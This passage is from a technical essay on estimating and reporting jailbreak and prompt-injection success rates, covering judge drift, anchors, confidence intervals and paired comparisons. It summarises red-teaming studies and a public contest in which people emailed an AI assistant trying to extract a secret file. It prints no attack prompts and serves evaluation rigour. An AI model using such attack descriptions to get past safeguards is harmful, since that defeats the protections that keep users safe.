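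A fresh run gives a better idea of the current danger but makes it harder to isolate the patch's effect. Suppose a replay gives 14% and a fresh run gives the 22% in the table. Apart from any replay bias, the patch cut the stored attacks' success rate by 26 points, and the attacker regained 8 points by adapting. Running both tests separates the loss of old prompts from the attacker's ability to replace them. If the tool also saves what it learns, the label "old library" is no longer accurate, and the 18-point fall combines the patch's effect with the tool's response to it. To limit this, the team can start every fresh run from the same saved copy and discard what the tool learns.

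### Controls and how they fail

When the old target is no longer available, the team can use an anchor model, which is an open-weight model that it keeps on its own machines and tests alongside the live service each time. The anchor's weights can't change, so if the team also keeps the serving software and hardware fixed, a shift in the anchor's score points to the library, the judge or the rest of the tool.

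The usual calculation subtracts the anchor's change from the target's. If the anchor were an exact copy of the old target, the new library and judge would move its score from 40% to 36%. Subtracting that 4-point fall from the target's 12-point fall gives 8 points as the patch's effect, which is correct for the September library and judge. With any other anchor, the team must assume that the new library and judge would have moved both models' scores by the same number of points.

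That assumption can fail. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the later version of Franco's study, reports that persuasion attacks succeeded 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1, about a point below tree search. On Opus 4.8, persuasion succeeded 3.00% of the time and tree search 8.5%. If a team replaced tree search with persuasion and used Opus 4.8 as its anchor, it would wrongly conclude that Fable 5.1 had become more than four points easier to attack. The different attacker model used on Fable 5.1 may explain part of this gap. If an anchor is already very easy to break, its score also has little room to rise when the library improves.

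The judge needs its own anchor, such as a set of stored responses with human labels. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, mixes such items into the stream of responses a judge scores. A change in the product can't affect these items, so if the judge's scores for them move away from the human labels, the judge has changed. In simulated streams of 1,200 items, Li replaced one Gemini judge with another partway through. With 200 labelled items, and one re-scored after every five ordinary ones, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on a set of assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on a set of summaries. With 50 labelled items, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each set.

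With too few labelled items, a team can also blame the wrong cause. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, the smaller set showed the change so slowly that the monitor attributed it to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant responses and 58 of 60 on the summaries. If the judge and the product change at about the same time, the method reports only the judge's change. The labels must also stay valid, so a team that revises its definition of harm has to relabel the items.

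Checking repeatedly for changes increases the risk of a false alarm. Li tested a common check that compares recent scores with a baseline after every new item and allows a 5% chance of error each time. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams of assistant responses. Li's method instead accumulates evidence in a way that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks.

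Repeated runs on one day show how much of a change could be noise. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used them in a crossed test of a judge that compares two models' answers. Yorke ran all eight combinations of criteria, output format and task description twice on the same answers to 500 prompts. Repeating the default set-up moved the total by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. One version of the instructions that put accuracy first changed outcomes on 6.7 percentage points more prompts than repetition did, while the total barely moved. Without the repeated runs, Yorke couldn't have separated this effect from the judge's inconsistency.

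Repeats matter even more for interactions, because each estimate combines the noise of four scores. With 50 goals and one attempt per goal, the estimate of the +6 interaction between the patch and library would have a standard deviation of up to 13 points. Reducing that to 2 points could take an average of about 44 attempts per goal in each cell. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests models on medical tasks, repeats every combination of model and harness so that it can report their interaction separately from rerun variation.

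But runs on the same day share that day's conditions. Gibert and colleagues had Claude Opus grade identical files twice at the same time, and the averages differed by 2.0 points in one round and 1.1 in another. Sonnet's scores shifted by 13 points over five days, which those repeats gave no sign of. The team can spread some repeats over several days, though the provider may change the service between them.

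The team can also handle shared conditions by interleaving. While both versions of the target are available, it can alternate between them in random order, so that busy hours and changes in the judge affect both equally. The judge should also see old and new responses mixed together. In Gibert and colleagues' repeated gradings, most of each shift came from a single session, which suggests that presentations graded together share an error. They later put competing versions into the same sessions to remove it. If the attacker learns, strategies it finds on one version can help it against the other, so each version needs its own copy of the library.

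When the team can't run the versions side by side, it can use the hourly log-probability test from Chauvin and colleagues to date a change. If the team has been running its jailbreak test every week, it can then compare the runs before and after that date, a design known as an interrupted time series. If nothing else varies from week to week, the difference between the averages of eight runs on each side has a standard deviation of at most about 3.4 points, compared with 9.5 for a single run on each side.

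However, the log-probability test can miss a new filter. If the tool's maintainers released a new library in the same week, the date fits both explanations, and the team would have to run the old library on the new target to tell them apart.

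## Reporting the uncertainty

Once the fictional team has worked out what moved its score, it still has to tell readers how far to trust the figure. An ASR of 40% can support several claims, and the margin of error depends on which one the team is making:

| Claim | What could have come out differently | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This setup succeeds on about 40% of these 50 goals | The draws in each run | An interval from repeated runs on the same goals |
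| It would succeed on about 40% of goals of this kind | The draws and the choice of goals | An interval that also resamples the goals |
| A real attacker would succeed about 40% of the time | The attacker's skill, patience and aims | No interval, only a description of the attacker tested |

The second claim requires the goals to represent some larger pool. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unseen, infinite population. Jailbreak goals usually come from a list that somebody wrote, so the interval applies to other goals like those on the list. Readers have to judge how closely these resemble the requests they worry about.

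The team reports no interval for the third claim because an interval describes how much a result would vary if the team sampled again from the same source, and it has never sampled real attackers.

A conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks authors to state which source of variation their error bars cover and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate such as an average). With eight runs, the standard deviation of a single run is 2.8 times the standard error of their average, so an unlabeled "±3" is ambiguous.

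### The Wilson interval

A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The usual interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate on n goals and the square root is the standard error. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution.

That approximation works poorly for small tests. With 1 success on 50 goals, the usual interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, even though a success rate can't be negative. With no successes, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the attack never works. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of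 the time. Simple bootstrap intervals, calculated by resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. Wilson's method keeps every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, using the standard error that the possible rate itself would produce. With z = 1.96, this gives

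centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

In March, the fictional team succeeded on 20 of 50 goals, so p̂ is 0.4 and z²/n is 0.0768. The centre is 0.4384/1.0768, or 40.7%, and the half-width is 1.96 × 0.0720/1.0768, or 13.1 points, so the interval runs from 28% to 54%. For 1 success in 50, it runs from 0.4% to 10.5%, and for no successes, from 0% to 7.1%.

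The formula requires one yes-or-no result per goal, and the goals must be independent. The result can be whether any of K attempts succeeded, as long as n is still the number of goals. The interval is about right for the claim about new goals, but it is usually too wide for reruns on the same goals because it includes the variation in difficulty between goals. It does not account for any random shift that affects a whole run.

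### Several attempts on each goal

When testers attempt each goal several times, the total number of attempts is the wrong n for the standard error formula. With ten attempts on each of the 100 made-up goals from the earlier example, the correct standard error is 2.1 points for a claim about new goals and 0.8 points for a claim about reruns on the same goals. Treating the 1,000 attempts as independent draws gives 1.0 point, which is wrong for both claims and makes the interval for new goals about half as wide as it should be.

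Monteuuis and colleagues pool this way when they count 1,000 prompts with five seeds each as 5,000 cases in their Wilson intervals. If each prompt gave the same result with every seed, there would be only 1,000 independent results, and an interval for new prompts would have to be 2.2 times as wide.

The remedy is to average the attempts on each goal first and treat each average as one observation. If s̄ᵢ is the average for goal i and s̄ is the average over all n goals, the standard error is

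√( Σ (s̄ᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Related goals need grouping too. On a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when the calculation grouped questions by passage. Ten rewordings of one phishing request form a similar group. The title of *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) summarizes the rule. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that even the grouped normal interval is too narrow when there are few groups.

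### A bootstrap over runs and goals

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme is complicated. Several runs over the same goals probably qualify, because each result shares its luck with the rest of its run and its difficulty with other results on the same goal. The team can arrange the results in a table with one row per run and one column per goal, then proceed as follows:

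1. Draw as many runs as there are in the table, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw as many goals as there are in the table, also with replacement, and use the same draw for every run. If the goals come in families, draw whole families.
3. Calculate the ASR from the resulting table.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

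The team skips the second step if its claim is only about these goals. For an any-of-K rate, each cell holds the outcome of all K attempts.

This procedure has two faults with opposite effects. Resampling R runs reproduces only (R − 1)/R of the variance between runs, which makes the interval too narrow. Resampling both runs and goals also counts the noise in individual results up to three times, which makes the interval too wide. With five runs of the 100 goals and a shared run-level shift of 4 points, the true standard error is 2.9 points and the bootstrap gives about 3.1 on average. With two or three runs, the result is hardly worth reporting, and the team should report each run's score instead.

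### Comparing two results

Suppose two runs of 100 goals each have success rates near 30%. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error for the difference of √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/100), or 6.5 points, so the gap has to reach about 13 points before its 95% interval excludes zero. The fictional team has only 50 goals per run, and the 95% interval for its 12-point fall extends from a fall of about 30 points to a rise of about 6.

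An observed gap would have to be at least 13 points to stand out, but if the true difference were exactly 13 points, about half of all such comparisons would miss it. The true difference would have to be about 18 points for an 80% chance of detection.

Using the same goals in both runs usually helps, because a goal that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the other. The team can then analyse the change on each goal instead of comparing the totals. Here is an example in which the ASR falls from 30% to 20%:

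| | Second run succeeded | Second run failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First run succeeded | 17 goals | 13 goals |
| First run failed | 3 goals | 67 goals |

The runs differ by 10 points, with an interval from −2 to 22 if they are treated as independent. The paired calculation uses the variance of the 100 per-goal changes, 84 of which are zero. This gives a standard error of √((0.16 − 0.10²)/100), or 3.9 points, and an interval from 2 to 18. A quick check avoids the normal approximation. If nothing had changed, each of the 16 goals with different results would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 3 would occur 2% of the time.

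Pairing helps more when the two runs tend to succeed and fail on the same goals. If their per-goal results have a correlation of 0.5, the 13-point threshold drops to 9. If the runs had shared only 8 successes instead of 17, the same 10-point fall would not have been distinguishable from noise even after pairing.

Making more attempts per goal strengthens the agreement by averaging out random variation. In Miller's worked example, which has 198 questions with difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference a test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

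### How many runs

Pairing can't remove a shift that affects a whole run, and only more runs can help with that. If the attacker happened to find a strong strategy early in the first run, many of those 13 goals may have changed for that one reason, which would make the 2% figure too small.

Miller's sample-size formula counts questions, but it adapts easily to runs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the shared shift, s the ordinary rerun noise and δ the difference the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm,

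runs per version = 2 × 7.84 × (σ² + s²) / δ²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². For the 100 made-up goals, s is 2.6 points, and the formula gives:

| Shared shift between runs (σ) | Runs to detect 5 points | Runs to detect 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 2 |
| 4 points | 15 | 4 |
| 8 points | 45 | 12 |

These figures assume that the team already knows σ. If it has to estimate σ from the same runs, it needs one or two more. With a shared shift of 4 points, increasing the number of goals from 100 to 10,000 would reduce the number of runs needed only from 15 to 11.

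### Zero successes

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each of n independent scenarios, the chance of no successes at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Anthropic reported no successful prompt injections against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with its strongest safeguards on. If the scenarios are independent, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is 2.3%. The Wilson interval ends at 2.9% because it splits the 5% risk of error between its two ends. With the same safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in one of 129 scenarios, so the test can't show whether the two models differ in their resistance to attack.

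The attacker made ten attempts per scenario, but scenarios are the right unit to count because attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. In Anthropic's results without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Had those successes fallen at random, they would have been spread over about 40 scenarios, but they occurred in only 11. Dividing 3 by all 1,290 attempts would therefore give too low a limit, 0.23%. The 2.3% limit applies to the share of similar scenarios in which this attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts.

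Large public contests make the same problem worse. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an AI assistant that held a secret file and read its own email. Within three days, 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails trying to extract the secret, and none succeeded. If the emails were independent, the formula would put the success rate below 0.075%.

The attempts clearly weren't independent. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant began to skip emails that looked like prompt injections, and around the 500th it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Earlier attacks had therefore made the assistant more cautious by the time later senders tried. Most senders also tried only once, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more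 dangerous.

A standard correction for groups of m attempts, with correlation ρ between results in the same group, is

effective number = total attempts / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 4,000 emails were variations on 30 basic ideas, used equally often, with a correlation of 0.5. The effective number is then about 60 and the upper limit is 5%, almost seventy times the naive figure. The 30 and the 0.5 are guesses, and we can't refine them using the contest results, because results with no successes contain no information about how successes cluster.

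In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) gives a later count of 6,000 failed attempts and warns that they don't guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attacker. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which, according to VentureBeat, also resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. These rates could not have been predicted from any interval calculated on the coding test.

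### Where the published recommendations disagree

Researchers have proposed several minimum standards for reporting success rates, and they conflict partly because they serve different claims:

| Source | Main advice | What it helps with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monteuuis and colleagues | Report the judge's temperature and how many unanimous verdicts a success needs. Use at least three seeds for absolute rates, but the seed can be omitted for rankings | Comparing papers |
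| Larsen | Take at least three responses per prompt, and ten or more for deployment decisions | Classifying individual prompts |
| Tamba | Report the judge's disagreement with itself beside the scores | Detecting an unstable judge |
| *Adding Error Bars to Evals* | Report standard errors, grouped and paired where possible | Claims about new questions |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Define the quantity, then check the goals and the judge | Any comparison |

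Monteuuis and colleagues allow rankings to be reported without the seed because the order of their configurations stayed the same across seeds. That is safe when the attacks' success rates are far apart. But if two attacks truly differ by 5 points and single runs have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the weaker attack will come out ahead in nearly a quarter of single-run comparisons. To judge this risk, readers need the number of runs and the spread of the scores, which the seed number doesn't provide.

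Three seeds also give an imprecise estimate of an absolute rate. With the same standard deviation, a typical 95% interval extends 12 percentage points either side of the average for three runs, 6 for five runs and 3.4 for ten.

Larsen's advice is based on drawing smaller samples from the 20 responses to each prompt and checking how often the sample's majority label matched the majority label of all 20. The labels matched 92.4% of the time with one response, 95.0% with three and 97.8% with ten. Part of this increase is built in, because the match has to improve as the sample approaches the full 20. A majority label is also the wrong measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. A request that the model answers 10% of the time counts as refused, yet 20 independent attempts would get at least one answer 88% of the time.

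Three attempts per goal is a sensible compromise for estimating the average ASR. If difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, Miller's formula implies that three attempts cut the variance by 44% compared with one attempt, and that more attempts can cut it by at most 67%. The remaining variance comes from the choice of goals.

Larsen and Miller disagree more directly about temperature. Larsen recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical deployments because responses become more consistent. Miller advises testers never to lower the temperature just to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, it answers each question either always right or always wrong. Reruns then give identical results, but the variance between questions triples, and sampling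 more answers per question can't reduce it. The two recommendations are compatible if the team tests at the temperature its customers use.

Tamba wants the judge's disagreement treated as a health metric in its own right. Measuring it requires only a second scoring of stored responses, but the choice of statistic matters. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) uses both percent agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

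kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two scorings agree on 96% of responses. If 30% of the verdicts are successes, chance alone would give 58% agreement, and kappa is 0.90. If only 2% are successes, chance alone would give slightly more than 96% agreement, and kappa is about zero, which means the judge is marking responses as successes almost at random.

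A judge can also give the same verdict every time and be wrong, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues put validity before intervals. In the first account of the March result, the true success rate was 25%, but the judge also counted 20% of failures as successes. The Wilson interval of 28% to 54% excludes the true rate. With 1,000 goals, the interval would narrow to between 37% and 43%, and the team would be more confident in the same wrong estimate.

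If the team knows the judge's true and false positive rates, it can correct both the estimate and the ends of the interval:

corrected rate = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 20%, the estimate becomes 25% and the interval 10% to 42%. The corrected interval is wider than the original, and uncertainty about the judge's error rates would widen it further. Chouldechova and colleagues want the error rates reported separately for each target and attack. I think they are right that an interval is worth calculating only after the team has checked what the judge counts as a success.

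### Red teaming without a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt some red teaming from these demands. Testers often want just one example showing that a system can produce some harmful behavior, and they may be looking for problems that nobody has thought to list as goals. One working jailbreak can be enough to justify a fix. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 after learning of a single bypass technique. A developer fixing such a flaw needs the prompts and responses far more than a success rate.

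Even when a jailbreak is reported only as an existence proof, a person should confirm that the response is harmful, because automated judges label many harmless responses as harmful. Replaying the prompt shows whether the success was a fluke. If 4 of 10 replays succeed, the 95% Wilson interval for that prompt's success rate is 17% to 69%. This is very wide, but even a 17% success rate would justify a fix.

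The exemption ends when the team draws a conclusion from the number of jailbreaks it found. A report of three jailbreaks in March and one in September compares rates without giving their denominators. The exemption doesn't cover a failed search either, because a failed search doesn't prove that anything exists. A developer who cites one as evidence of safety has to describe the attackers, their budget and the number of independent approaches they tried.

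### A model results paragraph

The following paragraph shows how a team could report a comparison between two snapshots. All the numbers are invented.

> Between 7 and 11 September 2026, the team attacked snapshots A and B on the same 100 goals, drawn at random from a pool of 2,000 requests that its usage policy forbids. It made eight runs against each snapshot, interleaved in random order, with one attempt per goal and the target's temperature at 1.0. Every run started from a fresh copy of strategy library 4.2. The judge scored 248 of 800 attempts on A as successes (31%, with single runs between 26% and 37%) and 176 of 800 on B (22%, between 17% and 27%). The 9-point fall has a 95% interval of 5 to 13 points for reruns on these goals and 4 to 14 points for new goals from the same pool. The intervals come from a bootstrap over runs and goals that kept each goal's results paired. Scoring the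 responses a second time changed 40 of the 1,600 verdicts (2.5%). For each snapshot, two people labelled 100 random responses that the judge had scored as successes and 100 that it had scored as failures. They confirmed 90 of the successes on A and 88 on B, and found 2 missed successes on A and 3 on B. Corrected for these errors, the rates are 29.3% and 21.7%, a fall of 7.6 points (95% interval for new goals: 2 to 13). These results do not cover other attack strategies or attackers who retry.

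The correction uses the precision formula from the audit of judges, including its second term for missed successes. It reduces the apparent improvement by more than a point, and the interval widens because 400 human labels are too few to measure the judge's errors exactly.

To support such a paragraph, and to let someone recalculate it later, the team should log:

- every attack prompt, response and verdict, with its goal, run, attempt number and time, including refusals, blocked requests and errors
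- the target's exact name and snapshot, system prompt, temperature, top-k and top-p settings, and any notice that another model answered
- the attacker model and its settings, the strategy library before and after each run, the order of the goals, the seed, the attempt limit and the stopping rule
- the judge's version, instructions, temperature and threshold, with all repeated verdicts and human labels
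- the source of the goals and any families among them, the rule for combining attempts, and the code that calculated the intervals
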